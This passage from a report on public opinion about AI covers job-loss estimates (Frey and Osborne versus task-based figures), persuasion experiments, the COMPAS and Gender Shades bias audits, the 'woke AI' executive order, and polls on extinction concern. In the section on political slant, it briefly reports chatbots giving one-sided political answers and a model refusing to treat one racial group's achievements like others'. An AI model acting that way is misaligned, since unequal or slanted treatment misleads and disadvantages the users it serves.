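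The longest international series comes from the polling company Ipsos, which asks whether products and services that use AI make people nervous. In 2023, an average of 52 percent of people across 31 countries said yes, and 54 percent said such products excited them, according to Ipsos' *AI is making the world more nervous*. Nervousness had risen more than any other AI measure since the previous survey 18 months earlier. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), part of an annual report on AI, puts nervousness at 52 percent again in 2025. As in Pew's American results, the level rose around the time ChatGPT appeared and was about the same two years later.

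Optimism also grew in many of the 30 countries Ipsos surveyed, where more people agreed in 2025 than in 2022 that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). People in those countries appear to have become more worried about AI without becoming less hopeful. In the United States, by contrast, excitement fell as concern rose.

In the most recent international evidence, a 37-country Pew survey, Lippert (2026) reports that awareness of AI is growing, and that concern is growing in some places but not everywhere. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* also finds that concern is especially widespread in high-income countries, as Ipsos did in 2023. Comparing the 2025 and 2026 medians is therefore risky. If the 12 additional countries in 2026 were mostly poorer ones with less concern, the median would fall even if nobody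 had changed their mind, so a fair comparison needs the same countries in both years.

### Changed minds or changed groups?

These series report only the totals for each date, not how individuals' answers changed, although several of the pollsters question the same people repeatedly. Members of Pew's American Trends Panel agree to take surveys regularly, and Roser notes that Gallup, Annenberg and Ipsos also use standing panels. A pollster could match the answers of members who took part in two surveys. The matched answers that Kestin and Soares collected at Harvard covered a single event.

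Simple arithmetic can fill part of the gap for age. The people in an age group change as they get older, so a group's opinion can shift even if no individual's does. Those who were 50 to 64 in 2026 had been 47 to 61 in 2023. If they had all kept their 2023 answers, about a fifth of the group would have come from the 30–49 bracket, where concern was 48 percent, and four-fifths from the 50–64 bracket, where it was 59 percent:

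0.2 × 48 + 0.8 × 59 = 56.8

Aging alone would have lowered the group's concern from 59 to about 57 percent, but it fell to 47 percent. Many people in their fifties and early sixties must therefore have become less concerned.

The same reasoning applies to young adults. About a quarter of those under 30 in 2026 had been too young for the 2023 survey. If the share who were mainly concerned had stayed at 42 percent among the other three-quarters, it would have to be 94 percent among the newcomers for the whole group to reach 55 percent. That is implausible, which means many of the older members must have changed their minds too. Both calculations assume that people are spread evenly across ages and ignore sampling error, but the gaps are large enough that some inaccuracy would not change the conclusions.

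Arithmetic is less useful for the parties, because people can change party at any time. Suppose that in 2023 there were 100 Republicans, 59 of them mainly concerned about AI. If 10 of those 59 then left the party and 10 people who were not mainly concerned joined it, concern among Republicans would fall to 49 percent, as Pew found, without anyone changing their mind about AI. It is unlikely that so many people switched and that views on AI divided those who left from those who joined so completely, but a smaller shift of this kind could account for some of the change. Pew could find out how much by comparing the same panel members' answers from 2023 and 2026.

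## Do beliefs about AI and jobs change when people get new information?

Polls can show that opinion has changed, but not which information changed it. Studies of the fear of job loss provide better evidence because researchers have given people forecasts, political statements and research findings about automation and then measured their beliefs. Economists have also disputed a well-known early estimate on this subject, Frey and Osborne's finding that 47 percent of US jobs were at high risk of automation.

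### How Frey and Osborne reached 47 percent

The 47 percent is the share of US workers in occupations that computers might become able to take over. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne started with official descriptions of 702 occupations, which covered about 138 million jobs. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they chose 70 they felt sure about and labeled each one 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if it could not.

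They then trained a statistical model to predict these labels from nine ratings of each occupation, such as how much manual dexterity, originality or persuasion it required. They chose these ratings because they expected computers to struggle with such work. The model gave each of the 702 occupations a probability of being automatable. They classed occupations above 0.7 as high risk, and these employed 47 percent of workers, about 65 million people. Occupations below 0.3 were classed as low risk and employed 33 percent.

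Frey and Osborne tested the model by training it on half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half. It scored 0.89, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. This shows that the labels followed a consistent pattern, but they could still have been wrong. If the researchers had consistently overestimated what computers could do, the model would have repeated the error.

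Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated". That number would also depend on wages, regulation and public resistance, and they left out any new jobs technology might create. Their time frame was "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two". But they also wrote that computers were likely to replace workers in the high-risk occupations "relatively soon", which made it easy to mistake the 47 percent figure for a forecast.

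### The 9 percent estimate and the authors' reappraisal

In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that only about 9 percent of jobs were at high risk of automation, using survey data on what individual workers do instead of judging whole occupations. Suppose one bookkeeper enters invoices all day and another spends half the week advising clients. An estimate based on occupations gives both the same risk, while one based on tasks gives the second a lower risk. Many workers in supposedly high-risk occupations do some work that is hard to automate, so the task-based total is much smaller.

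Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024), in *The End of Work Feels Near*, call such estimates an upper bound on the jobs that machines could replace, because new technology can also make firms more productive and so save jobs. Even the lower figure is therefore not a forecast of layoffs. Arntz and other economists had made a similar argument for a wider audience in a 2018 essay, *No need for automation angst but automation policies*, which said that automation did not mean the end of work.

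Frey and Osborne, in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, object to estimates based on the share of tasks that machines can do. Their example is the lamplighter, who lit gas lamps by hand. Cities replaced lamplighters with electric lights controlled from substations, although nobody had built a robot that could climb lampposts. An economist counting tasks would have concluded that the job was safe. The 9 percent figure is therefore a rival estimate, and someone who still prefers the 47 percent figure has not necessarily ignored a correction.

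In the same paper, written in 2023, Frey and Osborne also revised their views. In 2013 they had rated journalists, software engineers and art directors as low risk, but chatbots and image generators could now do some of that creative and social work. They concluded that the potential scope of automation had grown. Yet they did not expect generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code) to cause widespread job losses. They thought it would mostly make existing jobs easier, which would bring in more competitors and lower some workers' pay. They also doubted that simply building larger models would allow much more automation. They were judging the models of 2023, and AI has since advanced well beyond those.

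### An old number in new debates

The original estimate stayed in use long after economists had challenged it. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) used a questionnaire built from Frey and Osborne's ranking of occupations. The researchers gave it to 200 authors from two leading AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and readers of an article about a poker-playing AI.

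After ChatGPT appeared, writers compared new estimates with Frey and Osborne's. The NZ Herald discussed their Oxford study alongside an estimate by the bank Goldman Sachs that generative AI could automate the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs. The New Statesman complained that another new paper used the same faulty prediction techniques as Frey and Osborne. Even their own university, announcing their 2023 reappraisal in *Generative AI has potential to disrupt labour markets*, began by saying that ten years earlier the pair had "predicted that 47% of jobs are at risk of automation".

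Researchers still sometimes treat the estimate as a forecast. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, cite it as an example of experts forecasting large-scale job loss in the near future. These cases show that journalists and academics kept using the number, but not how many other people had heard of it or whether it influenced their beliefs.

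### More Americans expect job losses

Americans have become more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs. McClain and Park report that 71 percent of Americans in 2026 thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5 percent. The share expecting little difference fell from 14 to 10 percent, which accounts for most of the increase in pessimism.

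Over the same two years, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by only one percentage point. The two measures also moved differently within age groups.

| Age | Expected fewer jobs in 2024 | Expected fewer jobs in 2026 | Change | Change in share mainly concerned about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 61% | 73% | +12 | +16 |
| 30–49 | 66% | 74% | +8 | +4 |
| 50–64 | 69% | 72% | +3 | −9 |
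| 65 and over | 58% | 63% | +5 | 0 |

Among people aged 50 to 64, general concern fell by 9 points even though slightly more of them expected job losses. Some may expect to retire before the losses reach them, or may now think the benefits outweigh the losses. Among adults under 30, who have their whole careers ahead of them, general concern and the expectation of job losses both rose sharply.

### The country's jobs and one's own

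People are much more pessimistic about jobs in general than about their own. In early 2019, Arntz and colleagues surveyed 5,147 people aged 18 to 55 in the United States and Germany who were working or looking for work. More than half expected digital technology to raise unemployment, but only a little over a quarter were at least somewhat concerned about losing their own job to it within five years. The two answers were almost uncorrelated (0.09).

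People's worries about their own jobs and their expectations for the whole economy seem to have different sources. People who had been unemployed were more worried about their own job, as were people who did routine work, especially in the United States. Expectations for the whole economy depended much less on a person's job, and in the United States they depended partly on political views. A newspaper story about robots is therefore more likely to influence what readers expect for the country than for themselves.

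Part of the gap comes from differences between the questions. Arntz and colleagues asked about people's own jobs over the next five years but about unemployment at an unspecified time in the future. YouGov asked workers about automation within their lifetime, as described in Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026). That longer period should produce more worry than a five-year limit.

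*Automation from the Worker's Perspective* (2024) surveyed more than 9,000 workers in nine countries and found that more of them expected robots and AI to improve their safety, pay and autonomy than to harm them. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) reports that many people fear AI will displace them, but a majority are optimistic about its overall impact. The answers varied with age group and with how the survey framed the question. The preprint suggests that opinion may be unsettled because models of which jobs are vulnerable disagree so widely, with estimates as far apart as 47 and 9 percent.

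### Does a nearer date cause more worry?

If people remain calm because job losses seem far away, a forecast of earlier losses should alarm them. Anil Menon of the University of California, Merced, and Baobao Zhang of Syracuse University tested this idea in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). In March 2024 they randomly divided 2,440 US adults into four groups. Three groups read that AI capable of replacing workers in many professions, from software engineers to nurses, would arrive in a given year, which was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The fourth group read no forecast.

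Together, the forecasts made people more concerned about technological unemployment, but the nearer dates generally did not cause more concern than the distant one. None of the forecasts changed support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss on its own. Menon and Zhang suggested that people may have found the 2060 date more credible than a warning of imminent disruption.

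They described Americans' beliefs about automation as "stubborn" and "remarkably stable". But the experiment can't show that beliefs are stable over time, because they questioned each person only once. Participants could also reasonably ignore the date. Someone who doubts that AI will replace nurses at all has no reason to worry more when told it will happen in 2026 instead of 2030. The seven-point rise in Pew's polls between 2024 and 2026 also suggests that many Americans did change their expectations.

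### Optimistic and pessimistic politicians

In October and early November 2024, Battiston and colleagues surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, some of whom read a three-paragraph statement by a fictional politician. In the optimistic version, the politician promised higher productivity, new jobs and policies to promote AI. In the pessimistic version, the politician warned of job losses and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. Participants had to answer questions about the statement correctly before they could continue.

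In the control group, which read no statement, 64 percent thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 45 percent were willing to sign a petition about it. The table shows the effect of each statement relative to the control group, in percentage points.

| Statement | Politicians should intervene | Gave job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No clear change |
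| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |

The results may understate the effect of the optimistic statement. In it, a politician promised policies to promote AI, so someone who fully agreed with it could still answer that politicians should intervene.

The statements mostly changed the views of people who had believed the opposite. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had earlier described AI's effect on jobs in pessimistic terms. The pessimistic and balanced statements raised concern about job losses mostly among optimists. If early beliefs made people immune to opposing arguments, these statements should have changed their views the least. However, the pessimistic statement could hardly make people worry about job losses if they already did, which may explain part of this pattern.

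When the researchers questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later, in December 2024 and January 2025, they detected no lasting effects. The groups no longer differed in their demand for intervention or in their support for any specific policy. Battiston and colleagues note that much had happened in between, including Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government. About 40 percent of those who answered also said they had read at least one article or blog post about automation or AI.

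This follow-up was too small to rule out a small lasting effect. If the 2,991 people were spread evenly over the four groups, two groups would have had to differ by about 5 points for the difference to be distinguishable from chance. In the longest chatbot study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about a seventh of the effect lasted. A seventh of 6.7 points is about 1 point, which is almost certainly too small for this survey to have detected.

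### Reassuring evidence

Arntz and colleagues tested whether research findings could make people less pessimistic. In their 2019 survey, they told one randomly chosen group that digital technology "does not necessarily lead to a decline in employment", because it can make firms more competitive. They cited a study of 17 countries by the economists Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels, which found that hours worked stayed the same as robot use grew. A second group read the same study's finding that more qualified workers had displaced less qualified ones. The control group read neither.

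The reassuring message lowered concern about rising unemployment by 0.15 standard deviations. If concern follows a bell curve, that would move an average person from the 50th to about the 44th percentile of the control group. The effect is roughly as large as the gap in concern between Americans who distrust the government and those who trust it. The message about less qualified workers had little effect, probably because people already believed it. Almost 90 percent of participants expected automation to affect some social groups more than others.

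As in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, people who disagreed with the message could still learn from it. Expectations of higher unemployment fell among people who had been pessimistic or neutral about the future value of human work, but not among optimists. People's concern about their own jobs did not change significantly.

Less concern did not consistently change the policies people wanted. After reading the reassuring message, optimists wanted less government help, people with neutral views wanted slightly more, and pessimists wanted the same amount. On average, the researchers found no effect on support for policies, willingness to retrain or donations to charity.

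Four weeks later, 2,225 of the American participants answered some of the questions again. Those who had read the reassuring message were still less concerned than they would probably have been in the first survey without it. But the control group had also become less concerned, and the two groups no longer differed significantly.

Arntz and colleagues think a television program may be responsible. About a week before the follow-up, the comedian John Oliver devoted much of an episode of *Last Week Tonight* to automation and made an argument very similar to their message. The program may have hidden a lasting effect of the original message by reassuring the control group, or the original effect may have faded before the program reassured everyone. The researchers did not ask who had watched it, so they could not tell these explanations apart. People may also have answered differently because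 they had seen the questions before, although the control group's answers about inequality between workers changed little.

### Learning from use

People also get information about AI by using it. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia had 1,041 working-age British adults do three office tasks in July 2023: improve an email, judge two arguments and answer questions about a difficult text. They encouraged about half, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to.

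Participants who used ChatGPT did not become more worried about losing their job to technology. They saw AI as more beneficial to themselves and to society, and were less likely to see it as a threat to humanity. But they became more supportive of social programs and placed themselves further to the left politically. Haslberger and colleagues think participants expected to benefit personally but worried about other people, which fits the gap between what people expect for their own job and for the country.

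All the participants already had ChatGPT accounts when most people did not, so they may have been unusually comfortable with the technology. The researchers measured attitudes right after the tasks, so the experiment cannot show whether the good impression lasted. A worker whose employer introduces AI and then stops hiring would also draw a different lesson from using it.

### Stubborn beliefs, earlier exposure or weak messages?

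Pessimists responded to reassurance and optimists responded to warnings, which counts against one possible explanation for the small effects in these experiments, that people hold on to their beliefs whatever they hear. Participants' opinions also evidently did not rest on detailed knowledge that a new message would have had to overcome. In the control group of the study by Battiston and colleagues, only 24 percent knew that chatbots work by prediction, and about 12 percent knew roughly how many industrial robots their country had.

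Policy preferences are a poor test of whether beliefs resist change. Haslberger and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which Zhang told people about the risks of automation, either in general or for their own job. Participants changed their factual beliefs but not the policies they wanted. Someone can accept that automation will eliminate jobs and still oppose a basic income because it is too expensive. Haslberger and colleagues also describe an experiment by Gallego and others in which information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensating workers. Measuring only support for compensation would have missed this effect.

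Pretreatment, or exposure before the experiment, explains some of the results better. If people have already heard a message, it should have less effect than a new one, and Arntz and colleagues found this when they compared reassurance about employment with the familiar news that automation hurts less qualified workers. By March 2024, Menon and Zhang's participants had also been exposed to more than a year of news about what ChatGPT might do to jobs. But pretreatment does not easily explain why the pessimistic politician's statement had the largest effect in the other experiment, since it repeated what most people already believed. The statement may have reminded people of job losses just before they answered. The effect of such a reminder should fade quickly, as this one apparently did.

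The messages were also weak, and a small response to weak evidence is reasonable. One way to see this is with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the belief is false ÷ probability of the evidence if it is true)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 70 percent chance that AI will raise unemployment, so the odds against it are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. They then learn that robots did not reduce total hours worked in the past. If this finding is only 1.2 times as likely in a world where AI will not raise unemployment as in one where it will, the odds against are multiplied by 1.2 to give about 0.51, and the person should still put the chance of higher unemployment at 66 percent. If the finding were three times as likely, the chance should fall to 44 percent.

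The smaller change is easier to defend because past robots are a limited guide to future AI. Of the participants who rated the information from Arntz and colleagues, 87 percent called it trustworthy and 82 percent called it helpful. They could fully believe it and still keep most of their concern, because they were told only that technology does "not necessarily" reduce employment.

None of these experiments corrected a specific claim that participants already believed. To test whether people keep misreading the 47 percent estimate after being corrected, researchers could ask participants what they think it means, explain to a randomly chosen half that it was never a forecast of layoffs, and ask everyone again several months later.

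## Has concern about biased algorithms kept its place and its meaning?

Concern about AI and jobs has meant much the same thing since the 1980s, but concern about biased algorithms has changed meaning within a decade. In 2016 the best-known complaint was that software treated Black people worse than white people. By 2025 the US government was using "bias" to describe chatbots that favor progressive opinions. More than half of Americans say bias in AI worries them a great deal, but pollsters rarely ask which kind they mean.

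### Two early audits

Officials had worried about biased software before journalists tested it. In 2014 Eric Holder, then US attorney general, warned that risk scores might be bringing bias into the courts, and asked the US Sentencing Commission to study them. The commission didn't, so ProPublica's reporters did their own study for *Machine Bias*. They obtained the COMPAS risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who faced new charges within two years.

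COMPAS made mistakes about equally often with Black and white defendants, but of different kinds. Among people who did not reoffend, it had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white ones as higher risk. Among those who did, it had rated 28.0 percent of Black defendants and 47.7 percent of white ones as lower risk. The questionnaire behind the scores didn't ask about race. But one of the program's creators, Tim Brennan, told the reporters that a score loses accuracy if it leaves out things like poverty and joblessness, which are correlated with race.

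Defenders of COMPAS replied that a given score meant the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that no score can meet that standard and also avoid the kind of imbalance ProPublica reported, unless it predicts perfectly or both groups reoffend at the same rate. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) later found a partial solution for COMPAS that keeps the meaning of the numerical scores equal across groups and equalizes the error rates only in the high- and low-risk labels.

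Northpointe, which sold COMPAS, disputed ProPublica's results, and other researchers objected to the methods. But the argument about what scores mean is a counterframe, because those who make it accept the unequal error rates and propose another way to judge them. So people who still cite ProPublica's figures are not necessarily ignoring a correction.

The second well-known audit, *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), tested software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. Buolamwini and Gebru found that two standard collections of test photographs consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people (79.6 and 86.2 percent). They assembled a more balanced collection and ran three commercial systems on it. The systems misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. For women with the darkest skin, according to MIT News,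 two of the systems were wrong more than 46 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from random guessing.

Both audits gave people facts they probably hadn't known, and Coppock would expect new facts to have a longer-lasting effect than a change of emphasis.

### Where bias ranks among other worries

Most Americans now worry about bias in AI, but more of them worry about other dangers. Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked 5,410 adults about seven concerns in August 2024. It put the same questions to 1,013 US residents who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them. The table shows the percentages who were "extremely" or "very" concerned.

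| Concern | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People using AI to impersonate others | 78% | 65% |
| Misuse of personal information | 70% | 59% |
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| People not understanding what AI can do | 58% | 52% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |

Bias came last among the public's concerns, though only three points below fourth place, and fourth among the experts'. It was the only concern on which the two groups gave the same answer, although the experts were much less worried about AI in general.

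People are especially doubtful about AI in the kinds of decisions that first made bias a public issue. When Pew asked whether AI would do eight jobs better or worse than people, the public had the least faith in it for parole decisions (10 percent said better) and hiring (11 percent). Concern about bias may be one reason, but people may also think a human should make such decisions, however accurate the software is.

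A smaller survey separated two kinds of bias. Travis M. ran it for Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning and decision-making, and reported the results in *Study Report*. In October 2025, 403 Americans rated 16 concerns from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest. Ideological bias, meaning a system favoring progressive or conservative views, ranked eighth, and discrimination against groups ranked tenth. Their margins of error overlapped, so their order could be due to chance. The average rating for each was still above 2 ("somewhat concerned").

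More conservative participants were slightly less worried about discrimination. The correlation was −0.16, so political views accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in people's answers (0.16 × 0.16 = 0.026). The relationship is too weak to make discrimination a concern of only one political side.

Both surveys collected answers only once, so neither can show whether bias has moved up or down the list, or whether newer fears, such as extinction, have drawn attention away from it.

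### From discrimination to "woke AI"

Google's attempt to avoid bias in the first sense led to the dispute that did most to popularize the second meaning. In February 2024 the company added an image generator to its chatbot, Gemini. Users soon found that it drew racially diverse groups when asked for Nazi-era German soldiers, and added people who weren't white to pictures of the US Founding Fathers. A Google executive said the company had tuned Gemini to show a range of people and had failed to allow for cases "that should clearly not show a range" (quoted in MobileSyrup, 2024).

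Google apologized within weeks of the launch. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, senior vice president Raghavan (2024) admitted that some images were inaccurate or offensive and said the company had paused Gemini's generation of images of people. In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public (2024), chief executive Sundar Pichai wrote that some responses had "shown bias".

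Critics accused Gemini of racism against white people, which is still a complaint about discrimination against a group. But many also blamed the politics of the people who built it, and that complaint could apply to any chatbot answer, even one that mentions no group. Allaham and colleagues found that right-wing US news outlets were already writing about bias against conservatives in the same period.

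President Trump made the political complaint official in July 2025 with an executive order on the AI that federal agencies buy. The Trump administration's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) warns of "ideological biases or social agendas" in AI models and treats diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as one of the most destructive. Its examples include a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of other races, and one that told users not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse (Federal Register, 2025). The second example concerns a political opinion, while the first concerns unequal treatment of racial groups, as ProPublica's investigation did, but with a different group at a disadvantage.

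Entman's definition of a frame helps to show how much changed, since it covers causes and remedies as well as the problem.

| | Discrimination | Political slant |
|---|---|---|
| Problem | Software treats some groups worse than others | Chatbots favor one side's opinions |
| Usual explanation | Skewed data or careless design | Developers' political choices |
| Well-known example | COMPAS | Gemini's images |
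| Usual remedy | Audits, better data, more diverse teams | Rules requiring neutrality |

Framing bias as discrimination and framing it as political slant can call for opposite actions. Google tried to make Gemini's pictures more diverse, a familiar remedy for discrimination, and critics then cited the result as proof of political slant.

### From an order to contract language

The federal government has since turned the order into purchasing rules. 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), a Taiwanese summary of US press reports, described draft contract terms that would require companies to show that their systems complied and to let the government test them. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, objected that the standards were vague and that no language model could be perfectly accurate.

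The same summary described a Washington Post test of chatbots on about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave purely left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning answers 43 percent of the time, presented both sides 47 percent of the time and never gave only a right-leaning answer. If the summary is accurate, conservatives who complain of slant have some evidence for it. But the test measured only what the chatbots said, so it doesn't show that their developers intended the slant.

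On October 20, 2026, the Pentagon sent its purchasing officials templates for applying the order (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The White House rules are mandatory. They require models to be truthful and to act as "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and they bar developers from deliberately building in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

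The White House calls these requirements the "Unbiased AI Principles". They apply to large language models, the technology behind chatbots, so they would not cover a program like COMPAS or the face-analysis systems of 2018. In this part of US policy, an "unbiased" system is one without a political slant. Contract language could keep that meaning in use for years, because officials will repeat it with each purchase even if the public loses interest.

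### Has the public adopted the new meaning?

The evidence that ordinary Americans have followed the government is weak. If conservatives had come to think of AI bias mainly as a progressive slant, those in the Clearer Thinking study should have worried more than progressives about ideological bias. Travis M. found no such link, but he reported only correlations stronger than 0.15, so he may have left out a weaker one. The question also covered slant in either direction, so progressives may have been worrying about chatbots that favor conservatives.

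That study also suggests that the second meaning has joined the first without replacing it. Half the participants read longer descriptions of each concern. The description of discrimination still used risk scores in court as its example, nine years after ProPublica investigated them. The description of ideological bias used Gemini's images of the Founding Fathers and German soldiers.

The one relevant question that Pew has asked twice, in November 2021 and August 2024, is how well the people who design AI take the experiences and views of different groups into account.

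| Group | Very or somewhat well, 2021 | Very or somewhat well, 2024 | Not too or not at all well, 2021 | Not too or not at all well, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 51% | 42% | 11% | 21% |
| White adults | 48% | 40% | 13% | 20% |
| Women | 36% | 27% | 25% | 35% |
| Asian adults | 33% | 25% | 23% | 30% |
| Black adults | 25% | 19% | 32% | 38% |
| Hispanic adults | 23% | 17% | 33% | 39% |

Americans ranked the groups in the same order both times. The gap between white and Black adults in the "well" columns barely changed (23 points, then 21), and the gap between men and women stayed at 15. The central idea of the original frame, that AI serves some groups better than others, therefore held steady over almost three years that included the release of ChatGPT and the Gemini dispute.

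However, confidence in designers fell for every group, including white adults and men. A general loss of trust in AI companies fits the figures better than a reaction to Gemini's images, which may have led some people to conclude that AI companies neglect white people. Gemini can't be the main explanation, because the share who thought designers neglect women grew by 10 points, more than the 7-point rise for white adults.

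Despite years of reporting on biased algorithms, about four in ten people were unsure about this question in both years, whichever group Pew asked about. Both surveys took place before the executive order, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind.

### Does information about bias change opinion?

In the Clearer Thinking study, Travis M. randomly assigned 200 participants to read a one-sentence definition of each concern and 203 to read the definition and a longer description with examples. Average concern was 0.14 points higher on the 0–4 scale in the group that read the longer descriptions, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

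Travis M. concluded that more detail about AI's dangers does not meaningfully increase concern. That may be right, but the experiment is weak evidence about bias in particular. The 0.14 is an average over all 16 concerns, so a large effect for one of them might not show up in it. The text on discrimination also ended with a counterargument, that human prejudice may be harder to detect and fix than a machine's, which made it a poor test of what a one-sided warning would do.

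Another possible explanation is pretreatment, meaning that many participants had probably heard of the examples before the study. Nearly three-quarters said they knew at least a moderate amount about AI. The study had no follow-up, so it could not have shown whether an effect lasted. It also measured concern, but people could learn that a system is biased and trust it less, or want stricter rules for it, without becoming more worried about AI in general.

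### One word, two concerns

The original framing of AI bias as discrimination has lasted, but the word "bias" now also has a newer meaning. Concern about discrimination remains common, and Americans still think AI's designers overlook the same groups. Federal officials who buy AI now use "unbiased" in the newer sense. The available surveys suggest that the two concerns are about equally strong among the public, though the only study that measured them separately had 403 participants.

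Concern about AI "bias" is hard to track in polls because the word can refer to different problems. In 2024, Pew asked about "bias in decisions made by AI" without specifying what kind, so repeating the question could miss a shift from worry about face recognition to worry about chatbots' politics.

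## Do extinction warnings last, and do they push out other concerns?

In the spring of 2023, prominent people told the public that AI might wipe out humanity. More than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter asking researchers to pause work on some large AI systems for at least six months. In May, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction "a global priority". Critics replied that such warnings would distract from harms AI was already causing, such as biased decisions. Since then, Americans' concern about extinction has fallen and risen again. Experiments have found little sign that extinction warnings make people care less about other dangers, but these studies measured only immediate reactions.

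### Concern fell, then returned

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". The table shows the percentage who answered "very" or "somewhat".

| Date | Concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 (two polls) | 46% in both |
| November 2023 | 43% |
| December 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

YouGov questioned 20,810 adults for the first poll and 1,000 for the second. YouGov (2023) questioned 1,989 that November, and MarketingProfs reports a sample of 1,110 for December 2024. The seven-point drop between those last two polls is probably too large to be due to chance. The six-point rise that YouGov (2025) found between March and June 2025 is less certain, because two polls with four-point margins of error could differ by almost that much by chance.

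The drop looks like a framing effect fading, but we can't calculate how much of the effect remained without knowing how many people were concerned before the warnings. YouGov first asked its American question just after the open letter appeared. If 20 percent had been concerned beforehand, the warnings added 26 points, and 16 of those (62 percent) remained in December 2024. If 30 percent had been concerned, the warnings added 16 points, and only 6 (38 percent) remained. Polling in Britain suggests that concern did rise in 2023. New Humanist, citing YouGov, reports that the share of Britons who ranked AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction rose from 7 percent in 2022 to 17 percent in 2023.

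Concern about extinction also seems to have moved separately from concern about AI in general. Pew's measure of general concern stayed at 51 or 52 percent between August 2023 and August 2024. Many Americans may therefore have stopped worrying about extinction while remaining uneasy about AI. The two concerns varied with age in opposite directions. In April 2023, 60 percent of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of those 65 and over. In Pew's survey that August, the older group was more concerned about AI in daily life, by 61 to 42 percent.

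In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, concern had risen to 61 percent among liberals but was almost unchanged among conservatives, at 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If liberals make up a quarter of adults, their increase alone would raise the national figure by almost five points (0.25 × 19).

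Liberals and conservatives had nearly equal levels of concern after the 2023 warnings, so those warnings can't explain the gap. Something later must have affected the two groups differently, perhaps President Trump's support for AI, which may also explain why the parties traded places in Pew's polls. Conservatives' concern may have dipped with the national figure in 2024 and then recovered, so their steady total doesn't show that they ignored everything after 2023.

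### What people mean by "concerned"

YouGov's results are hard to interpret because its question is ambiguous. People may be concerned because they think extinction is likely, or because it would be terrible even if unlikely. Someone who puts the chance at 1 percent could reasonably be very concerned. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, asked Americans to estimate the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1 percent, and the median was around 15 percent.

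The second April 2023 poll asked people how concerned they were about nine possible causes of extinction and how likely they thought each one was. The table compares six of them.

| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned | At least somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% |
| Inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
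| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

People's answers about likelihood and concern were close for AI, but far more people thought an act of God likely than were concerned about one. Concern about AI could therefore change because people feel differently, even if they expect the same things to happen.

YouGov designed the second poll to check whether the first had exaggerated concern. In the first, YouGov asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and about the proposed pause, mentioning "profound risks", before asking about extinction. In the second, it asked about the pause after extinction, listed AI alongside the other causes and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10 percent did. Concern was 46 percent again, so the earlier questions probably had little effect on the first result.

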